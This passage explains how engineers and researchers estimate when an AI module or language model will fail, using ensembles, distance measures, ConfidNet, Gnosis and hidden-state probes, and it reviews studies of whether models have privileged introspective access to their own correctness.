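Measuring agreement takes a lot of computation. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and Jaeger and colleagues ran each image 50 times for Monte Carlo dropout. In a typical case from Mudgal's study, a plain answer took 30 to 120 tokens, while five samples plus a larger model's answer to the uncertain questions took about 640 in total. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation by training a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from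 the model's internal activity, so that later questions need only one run.

Comparing several networks' answers is a useful check only if the networks don't all fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of five networks is wrong on 10% of images. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on about 1 image in 100,000. But if 2% of images contain something that misleads every network, because they all learned from the same data, then all five are wrong on about 1 image in 50, and they may well give the same wrong answer.

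Language models do make such errors. One of Mudgal's models, Gemma3-1B, repeated the same wrong answers so consistently that its semantic entropy was close to zero on every question set. Larger studies looked at hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, on questions where the model had the correct answer available. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples with both high token probability and low semantic entropy, so combining the two signals would not have caught them.

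Even when errors vary between runs, the extra runs may not be worth the computation. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write several programs for each problem. They measured agreement by how widely the models' internal states spread across those programs. This measure was not consistently better than signals from a single run at predicting which problems a model would solve.

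Controllers built from paired internal models compare a module's prediction with what then happened. This gives them a related error signal without extra runs, but only after the outcome is known.

### Distance from the training data

A module often fails on inputs unlike those it learned from, so an input's distance from the training data can signal likely failure. Engineers measure this distance by comparing features, the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its output. Comparing images pixel by pixel is much less useful because a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel.

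Trust Score, a method from 2018 that Corbière and colleagues describe, uses two distances:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

Suppose the camera module outputs "clear" for an image whose features are 2 units from the nearest clear corridor in the training data and 6 units from the nearest blocked one. The score is 6/2 = 3. If the distances were 4 and 5, the score would be 5/4 = 1.25. A score below 1 means that the image is closer to another class than to the one the module chose.

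To use Trust Score, an engineer has to store the training examples and search them for every new input. Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, because the nearest and farthest examples end up almost equally far away. In Corbière and colleagues' experiments, Trust Score did better than softmax for a simple network that read handwritten digits. It did worse on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.915. On street scenes, where the network classified every pixel, Trust Score's AUROC was 0.683 against softmax's 0.844, although the researchers could search only a small sample of the training pixels.

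A module can also succeed on an unusual input and fail on an ordinary one. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It may correctly recognise a species of ape that was absent from its training data, and it may misclassify an ordinary picture of a bear. If researchers test an outlier detector only on whether it picks out unusual images, they would reward it for rejecting the ape and accepting the bear.

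The robot could have the same problem after the company replaces the carpet on one floor. Suppose 20 of 100 camera images show the new carpet and the module gets 4 of these wrong. It also gets 8 of the 80 familiar images wrong, because of glare. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar image catches 4 of the 12 errors and raises 16 false alarms. The failure rate is higher on the new carpet, 20% against 10%, but most of the errors are on familiar images.

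### ConfidNet

A second network can learn directly from the first one's mistakes. Corbière and colleagues built an early version, ConfidNet, in 2019. They trained it to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, rather than the highest softmax probability, which can be high even when the output is wrong.

Suppose the camera module gives "clear" a probability of 0.60, "person" 0.30 and "cart" 0.10, and there is a person in the corridor. The usual confidence is the highest probability, 0.60, but the true-class probability is 0.30. If the true class has a probability above 0.5, no other class can exceed it, so the output must be right. If it has a probability below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the output must be wrong. Between these values, the output can be right or wrong.

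When the robot is in use, nobody has told it the true class, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the classifier's features. Its training minimises the average squared difference between the estimate and the actual value on examples with known answers:

loss = (1/N) × Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here N is the number of examples, cᵢ is the true-class probability for example i, and ĉᵢ is ConfidNet's estimate of it. The classifier stays fixed, so adding ConfidNet doesn't change its predictions. The extra computation is small.

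ConfidNet beat softmax, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score in all six of the original experiments, but often narrowly. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.921, against 0.915 for softmax and 0.921 for Monte Carlo dropout. The gain was larger for one small digit-reading network, where average precision rose from 38% with softmax to 57% with ConfidNet. Average precision is roughly the proportion of flagged outputs that are errors, averaged over different thresholds. In the broader benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues three years later, softmax did better overall than ConfidNet.

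One difficulty was that the second network had few errors to learn from, because a good classifier gets almost all of its training examples right. Corbière and colleagues tried training the second network on images that the classifier had not seen, using 10% of the data. For the small digit-reading network, average precision fell from 57% to 33%, because a classifier that is right more than 97% of the time also makes few errors on a small set of new images.

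On CIFAR-10, learning their target, the true-class probability, gave a somewhat higher average precision (50%) than learning only whether each output was right or wrong (48%). They suggest that the probability carries finer information. For example, it distinguishes an output that was nearly right, with 0.45 on the true class, from one with only 0.01.

### Gnosis

A second network can use more than a language model's output. Each layer of the model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. It also produces attention maps, which record how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The simplest way to use this material is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. An engineer fits the weights using answers known to be right or wrong. Probes can work even before the model starts to answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that probes predicted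 success on maths and programming tasks much better than surface features such as question length.

Gnosis, from December 2025, reads a whole answer rather than a single token. It adds about 5 million parameters to a frozen language model, meaning one whose own connections no longer change, and has two branches:

- The first branch takes the last layer's hidden states for all tokens and compresses them to a fixed length. It then looks for patterns among neighbouring tokens and across the whole answer.
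- The second takes attention maps from every fifth layer and shrinks each to a fixed grid. It summarises how concentrated and how local the attention is, and then combines the summaries across layers.

A small final network turns the two results into a probability that the answer is correct. Both branches work with fixed sizes, so checking an answer takes about 25 milliseconds, almost regardless of its length. At 24,000 tokens, Gnosis was about 99 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a separate network trained to score answers.

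The developers trained a separate Gnosis for each of five models with between 1.7 and 20 billion parameters. They used about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions. A program marked the answers against known solutions, so no person had to label anything. For the largest model, the whole process took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

They then tested it on competition maths, new trivia questions and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions in 14 subjects, which they had not used for training. On maths, token entropy had an AUROC in the mid-0.7s and Gnosis reached 0.95 to 0.96. A learned probe that read only the final token of the answer scored 7 to 18 points out of 100 below Gnosis across the tests. The table gives AUROC for the smallest model, with each branch alone and with both.

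| | Competition maths | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The second branch clearly helps only on maths. On trivia, adding attention maps to hidden states leaves AUROC at 0.87, and on MMLU-Pro the attention maps alone do as well as the full system. Errors were also hardest to catch on MMLU-Pro, where about a third of the small model's answers were wrong and average precision for finding them was 0.56, compared with 0.94 on maths and 0.92 on trivia.

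Gnosis also did well against much larger judges. On maths, it beat two 8-billion-parameter reward models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the question and answer and gave a score. It also beat Gemini on MMLU-Pro, but in some other comparisons it only matched the judges.

The comparison shows that, for familiar kinds of question, a small network with access to a model's internal activity can replace a larger outside judge. It doesn't show that the small network is a better judge in general, because Gnosis had trained on maths and trivia questions like those in the tests, while Gemini worked from a single prompt with no examples. A poor prompt can greatly lower a judge's score. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418, below chance, and attributes this to a prompt that nobody had adapted to the model.

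Gnosis's estimates were nearly as good after 40% of an answer's text as at the end, so a system could use them to stop a failing attempt early. A version trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also worked on larger models of the same family, with an AUROC of 0.93 on maths, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. It transferred less well between models that reason at length and models that answer directly.

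The tests excluded all attempts without a usable final answer, which were 36% of the 8-billion-parameter model's attempts on maths. These attempts are failures too. They are easy to detect once the model has stopped, but the AUROC figures don't show whether Gnosis would have predicted them.

### What a trained estimate follows

A monitor can score well overall without learning to recognise errors in general. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open language models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the predictions tracked.

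The experiments used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with four and ten options, which made five sets in all. Each model estimated its accuracy before answering. Training adjusted a small number of added connections and a linear probe at the end of the network. The test questions covered topics absent from the training questions, such as ophthalmology in the medical set.

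Before training, the researchers asked the models to estimate their accuracy as a percentage. These estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the difference may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number in words. An untrained probe gives arbitrary values, so the researchers could not compare probe estimates from before and after training.

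To see what the probe had learned, Yax and colleagues separated two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options, with both logarithms in the same base. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but accuracy is 0.97 if the first option is correct and 0.01 if the second is.

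On the medical test questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were close to the truth for questions that the model answered correctly with high probability, but far too high for many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. The estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy of guessing among four options, although a model that always picks the same wrong option has an accuracy of 0%.

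The pattern was reversed on arithmetic, where the estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The arithmetic test questions were easy multiplications, and the training questions included easy additions and harder multiplications, so the two sets were much more alike than ophthalmology and surgery. When the researchers gave medical and academic questions to models trained on arithmetic, the estimates followed consistency again. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the more the estimate tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

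The order of learning supports this account. Early in training, the estimates already followed consistency. Later, on the academic and medical sets, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. The models had learned how well they did on particular material, which did not carry over to other topics.

Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe in the middle of the network, because a probe at the end might only recover the model's consistency from the output probabilities. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but the estimates still followed consistency, so the signal exists well before the output.

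These results explain why confident, repeated errors go undetected. If a false statement appears often enough in the training text, a model can learn it as firmly as a true one. The model's output probabilities are then concentrated in both cases, and its internal states may be similar too. A probe that reads these similar states cannot tell them apart unless its training included the same false belief or a very similar one.

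A monitor that relies only on consistency can still get a respectable overall score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives concentrated probabilities on 80 and gets 60 right, and it gives spread-out probabilities on the other 20 and gets 5 right. The monitor's AUROC is about 0.68. If it flags the 20 questions with spread-out probabilities, it catches 15 of the 35 errors but misses the 20 that the model makes with the most confidence.

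Yax and colleagues tested fairly small models that answered factual questions without writing out their reasoning, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently. The researchers also suspect that no finite system can fully represent the limits of its own knowledge.

### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Experiments on programming show a similar loss outside the training data. Campos and colleagues asked two models whether programs they had written were correct, then tried to predict whether each verdict was right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the programming language used in training and for a new one. A "selected probe" reads only six directions in the hidden state, chosen because changing them changes the verdict.

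| | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, output probability | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, selected probe | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b, output probability | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b, selected probe | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Output probability is the weakest signal in the table, but it performs almost as well in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe loses most of its lead over output probability when the language changes. The selected probe keeps more of that lead, but it has no such advantage for gpt-oss. Changing the kind of task hurt performance more. When Campos and colleagues trained the Qwen3-Coder probes on programming puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, AUROC fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, which is no better than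 chance.

The probes had also learned less about individual programs than their scores suggest. When the methods predicted whether a program was correct, rather than whether the verdict on it was correct, their AUROCs in a new language were 0.67 to 0.81. Among programs that attempted the same problem, they were only 0.58 to 0.64. Much of the apparent skill came from recognising problems on which the model usually fails. This helps in deciding which problems need testing, but not much in choosing the best of ten attempts at one problem.

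A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers collect wrong answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of true and false answers, but only 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself. The direction in the hidden states that separated true from false answers was almost unrelated between the two sets, so the probe had learned a real difference between the prepared answers that did not help it detect the model's own mistakes.

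Even on familiar problems, a probe can do well on average but still miss most errors of one kind. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems. They restarted failed attempts from many points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. This divided the failures into attempts at problems that were hopeless from the start, attempts that one step made unrecoverable, and attempts that could still have succeeded until the end.

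Their probe was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. But for the larger model, it gave a confidence of at least 0.5 to 81% of the failed attempts that a single step had ruined and to nearly the same proportion of the hopeless ones, compared with 47% of attempts that could still have succeeded. This did not show up in the average calibration because most attempts were correct. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, did almost as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.77.

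Some of these signals may not be specific to the model that made the error. *Grounding Probes* detected hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model that read the text, which raises doubts about whether such estimates are self-assessment.

### Resemblance to known failures

All these methods depend on cases whose outcome someone has already checked. ConfidNet and Gnosis learn directly from marked answers. A softmax classifier learns its probabilities from labelled examples, and Mudgal set the entropy thresholds using questions with known answers. Distance from the training data indicates a risk of failure only if the module has been wrong more often at that distance before. Each monitor compares a new case with earlier ones by their probabilities, spread of answers, features or internal network activity, and estimates the chance of failure from the outcomes of similar cases.

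Suppose the camera module has classified 1,000 earlier images as clear, each with a softmax probability above 0.95 and agreement among all five networks, and 980 of those classifications were right. The higher module can reasonably assign a confidence of 0.98 to the next such image. It will also assign 0.98 to the first image of the poster that the camera module mistakes for an open doorway, if all five networks make that mistake. An engineer can then add the poster to the monitor's training data, which will help with that poster and very similar ones.

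## Whether self-assessment is knowledge of oneself

Monitors learn from cases whose outcome someone has checked, and an outside observer with the same records could learn from them too. For example, an engineer with no access to a camera module's inner workings can predict from its error log that it will fail at dusk. So whether a system that predicts its own failures knows something about itself depends on how it arrives at the prediction and on whether an outsider could do as well.

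### First-order and second-order accounts

On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the decision. Softmax confidence works this way, because the highest score determines both the output and the confidence. On a second-order account, a separate process uses its own evidence and the decision to infer how well the decision process did.

Fleming and Daw built a Bayesian model that covers both accounts. Applied to the delivery robot, it starts with a corridor that is equally likely to be clear (d = 1) or blocked (d = −1). The camera module receives noisy evidence x, which follows a normal curve centred on d with a standard deviation of 1. It outputs "clear" if x is above 0 and "blocked" otherwise, which makes it right 84% of the time. A monitor then computes confidence from evidence y. The model has three versions, which differ in how y relates to x:

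- First-order: y is the same as x.
- Postdecisional: y is x plus new evidence that arrives after the decision.
- Second-order: y is a separate noisy sample of the same corridor, with a correlation of ρ with x.

In the first-order version, an x of 0.3 leads to the output "clear" with a confidence of 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.3)), or 0.65. Confidence never falls below 0.5, because the module always outputs the option that x favours. With two options, reporting an error means reporting a confidence below 0.5, so a first-order system can report uncertainty but never an error.

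In the postdecisional version, confidence in an answer can fall below 0.5 after the module gives it. If the camera module reports "clear" at x = 0.3 and then receives a further sample of −1.2, the total is −0.9 and confidence in "clear" drops to 0.14.

In the second-order version, the monitor has no access to x and has to infer it. It combines its own evidence with the action a, which is the camera module's output:

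P(d | y, a) ∝ P(d | y) × P(a | y, d)

Suppose that y is −1 and that x and y are uncorrelated and have the same spread. Given y alone, the probability that the corridor is clear is 0.12. But the camera module has output "clear", which it does in 84% of clear corridors and 16% of blocked ones. This multiplies the odds of a clear corridor by 5.3, raising its probability to 0.42. The monitor still reports a probable error, but with less certainty than y alone would justify.

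The action is evidence here because it carries information about x that the monitor lacks. In the postdecisional version, y already contains x, so the action adds no information.

If ρ is 0.6 instead of 0, the camera's output multiplies the odds by only 3.8, because y already reflects part of x. If ρ is 1 and the noise levels are equal, y and x are identical and the monitor can no longer detect errors. A stronger correlation between a monitor and its module can therefore make the monitor worse at detecting errors, even when its evidence is as accurate as before.

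The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the camera module's reliability. If dirt on the lens has reduced the camera's accuracy from 84% to 69%, the confidence in the uncorrelated example should fall from 0.42 to 0.23. A monitor that still uses 84% will be overconfident.

Fleming and Daw compared the model with an experiment in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Confidence separated right from wrong judgments better when people gave it after deciding than before, as the second-order version predicts. But people who rate their confidence later may also have had more time to gather evidence, in which case the postdecisional version would predict an improvement too. Another common finding, that confidence typically rises for right decisions and falls for wrong ones as evidence gets stronger, is even less decisive because all three versions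 reproduce it.

The second-order computation is the same one a person would use to judge somebody else's decision. The robot's higher module could assess another robot's camera in the same way. A second-order monitor can therefore report errors without any special knowledge of itself.

### The argument from error prediction

The case that language models know themselves often runs as follows:

1. Language models can predict their own errors.
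2. They could do this only with information from inside themselves.
3. Therefore, they have knowledge of themselves.

The first premise is true for many models on familiar kinds of question. The second is much more doubtful, because some questions are hard for nearly every model. A model that expects to fail on an obscure question about medieval tax law may be relying on something anyone could guess, that obscure questions are hard.

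Researchers test the second premise by asking whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that an observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the hypothesis that models have such access and can use it to explain their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as requiring a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

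They illustrate this with someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them while they slept, and correctly reports a fever. The report is accurate and caused by the person's own temperature, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Their experiment concerned a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game), and then classified their temperature as high or low. The answer was nearly always "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no more accurate about their own temperature than other models were given the same sentence and a description of the prompt.

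Felix Binder and others, however, trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues, who describe the experiment, call the overall evidence mixed.

### Self-prediction and prediction by another model

The most important thing for a monitor to assess is whether an answer is correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a large set of academic multiple-choice questions.

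When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Qwen also answers more of the material correctly, scoring 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%, so it is better able to spot a wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues then removed the answers, so each predictor could judge only from the question. Llama's accuracy was 77.6% and Qwen's was 78.2%, and neither had a clear advantage in predicting its own performance.

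These accuracies are a weak test on their own, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly and always predicting success would score about the same. AUROC is more informative, and Xiao and colleagues report it for a general predictor, a Qwen3-8B model trained on the records of eight models.

| Model whose answers are judged | Predictor trained only on that model's record | General predictor |
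|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.877 |

All the predictors in the table are versions of Qwen3-8B, so the top left figure is for a model trained to predict itself. The general predictor did better, but it was also trained on about eight times as many examples. More surprisingly, it did at least as well as the predictors trained specifically on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, even though its training included no answers from either model.

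The general predictor can use several sources of information that do not depend on which model gave the answer. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, the predictor may be able to answer the question correctly itself, and the wording of an answer gives clues about whether it is right. When Xiao and colleagues removed the wording and then the chosen option, accuracy fell each time.

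The general predictor handled a change of model better than a change of subject matter. On trivia questions, its AUROC (0.896) was almost the same as that of a predictor trained on trivia (0.895), but its calibration error was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

An outsider with a good record can also predict behaviour other than errors. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models were shown their own measured history and predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same history correlated at 0.28.

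A version of Gnosis trained on a small model worked nearly as well on larger models in the same family as versions trained on those larger models. The signs of failure it learned are therefore largely common to the family, and detecting them does not show that a model knows itself in particular. The small remaining difference could reflect information specific to the larger models or a closer match between training and use.

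### Questions on which models disagree

A comparison over all questions can hide privileged access, because models succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions. Both are right on 60, both are wrong on 20, and only one is right on the remaining 20. A monitor that predicted A's success using only B's actual results would be correct on 80 questions and wrong on all 20 where the models differ.

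In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this idea to look for what a model's own hidden states add. They fitted linear probes to the hidden states that Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B produced while reading a question. Some probes predicted whether the same model would answer correctly, while others predicted whether a different model would.

Across all questions, probes on another model's states usually did as well as probes on the model's own. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on only the questions where the two models differed. The model's own states gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and question set, but gave no advantage on maths questions.

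A plausible explanation is that models store different facts, so a model's hidden states can show whether it has retrieved a particular fact. The difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure, which any model can detect. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as this explanation predicts.

The advantage was small, though. In a repeat that added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outside observer, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC across layers for the three original models. The published figures imply that even the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, where 0.5 is chance.

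The outside probe is also at a disadvantage because the test includes only questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. Any sign in the outside model's states that it will succeed therefore points to the wrong prediction about the other model. This can happen only if those states carry some model-specific information, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. But it probably overstates how much an engineer would gain by using a model's own states on ordinary questions.

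### Using a state and representing it

A model might use information that no outsider has and still not know anything about itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two necessary conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which requires that the task not be solvable from the input alone. The other is second-order computation, which requires the system to represent something about its own first-order states, such as "my answer was a guess".

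Every output of a language model depends on its hidden states, so that dependence is not enough to make an output a self-report. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its hidden states too, but nobody would say that it is reporting on itself. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state get too large. The rule might be very accurate, but it would not represent anything about the model's normal processing.

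They applied the conditions to experiments by Li Ji-An and others, in which models predicted labels derived from their own hidden states. The experimenters showed a model descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They sorted the model's hidden states for these descriptions into two groups, gave it examples of the grouping, and asked it to label new descriptions. Success looked like evidence that the model could read its own states.

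Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. These classifiers matched or beat Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B at predicting groupings based on the main direction of variation in the hidden states. In another test, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before using them to define groups, so the groups no longer matched the descriptions' meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

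A second set of experiments tested conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt stated, and gave a similar result. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is Rome, the hidden states can indicate whether "Paris" or "Rome" is stronger. Gemma-3-27B predicted the strength of the learned answer, in three categories, with 48% accuracy. A classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" reached 57%.

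### Tampering and odd input

Some experiments meet the condition of privileged access by design. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern representing a concept to the hidden states of Claude models, and the models sometimes reported an injected "thought". Nothing in the prompt revealed which trials contained an injection.

The reports could still have a simpler explanation. In Lindsey's design, every injected trial was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would give the same answers as one that detected tampering. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the experimenters leave its hidden states unchanged.

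Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B at first reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false reports on normal trials and a fair number of correct ones on injected trials. But they also reported an injection in many gaslight trials. When the models could also answer "textual manipulation", Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed when it had three options.

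This shows that the original design cannot separate awareness of tampering from sensitivity to odd input, but not that the models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor might represent what is in a hidden state without representing whether the prompt or an experimenter put it there. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used because it was not available outside Anthropic.

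*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could control their own states rather than report them. A model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each. The score came from a probe that measured a property of its hidden states, such as how positive they were, but the model was not told this. Because the visible text stayed the same, the model could raise its score only by changing its hidden states.

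In an illustrative set of results from the middle layer, the probe's positivity reading rose over time whether the scoring rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Across four Llama and Qwen models and three sets of sentences, the feedback had some statistically significant effects, but they were small and inconsistent.

### A signal stored after the answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for an inner evaluation. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable token, and stated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second one. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

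The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues tested what predicted whether the model would reject a wrong first answer. The probabilities of the answer's tokens did not predict this (AUROC 0.48), and the model's stated confidence was a better predictor (AUROC 0.74). This fits the second-order account, because a system that relied only on the evidence behind its answer would have no basis for rejecting that answer.

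The researchers then fitted a probe to the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. For wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.96 whether the model would reject them, while the best combination of outward signals reached 0.72. This hidden state cannot depend on later text in the prompt, so the evaluation preceded the request to check the answer. However, the 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, and the model still accepted most of its errors.

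The same position also held some information about whether a new attempt would succeed. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe distinguished successful from unsuccessful changes with an AUROC of 0.61. The outward signals did no better than chance.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the stored signal affects behaviour by scrambling the answer's representation in the prompt. Error detection fell from a d′ of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer raised d′ to 0.89. Removing the signal at the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

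These results are good evidence for a second-order architecture in Fleming and Daw's sense, in which the evaluation is partly independent of the process that chose the answer. They are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because Gemma also detected errors in answers it had not written, with a d′ of 2.57 even for plausible wrong answers, compared with 1.67 for its own. The signal may therefore represent how well an answer fits a question, regardless of who wrote it. The experiment cannot show that Gemma has privileged access to its own correctness, because it did not include a comparison with another model reading the same text.

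### Explanations and reports of preferences

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did make such a comparison, for explanations. A model might judge from a patient's description that he has heart disease and explain that his age was decisive. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a similar patient of a different age, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

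gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

In 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from all 18 models helped. To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations helped more for every family tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations.

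An outside explanation thus provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the rest may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, which an outsider could also read if the developer made it available. The Gemma 3 models, which do not write out such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, 1.7 points. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

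Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves on a related task. They trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". To test for privileged access, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result is compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues, because the task was different and the models were much smaller than most of those Mayne and colleagues tested.

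A self-report can also match behaviour without arising from the process that produces the behaviour. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) draw this distinction in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had randomly generated preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine, but the training text never stated them.

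The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe what it had learned. Early in training, the preferences inferred from its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. The intended preferences were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense.

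Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of components, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The accurate reporters therefore probably used some of the same stored information for reporting as for choosing. An outsider could still work out the preferences by watching enough choices, so the experiment is better evidence of a causal link between report and behaviour than of privileged access.

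### What an inner signal adds to an outside judge

An estimate can be useful to an engineer without being self-knowledge. If an outside model catches 80% of a module's errors, that is as useful as the module catching them itself. Xiao and colleagues' general predictor took about an eighth of a second per answer and could assess several models, including ones new to it. An outside model also keeps working when an engineer replaces the module, though it may need recalibration.

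Privileged access matters when an engineer already has a good outside judge and is deciding whether to add an internal monitor. Suppose the outside judge assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and an internal signal divides them into two groups of 50. If 45 are right in one group and 35 in the other, the system can replace 0.80 with 0.90 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, and send the second group to a person. If 40 are right in each group, the internal signal adds nothing for these answers, even if it predicts errors well on its own.

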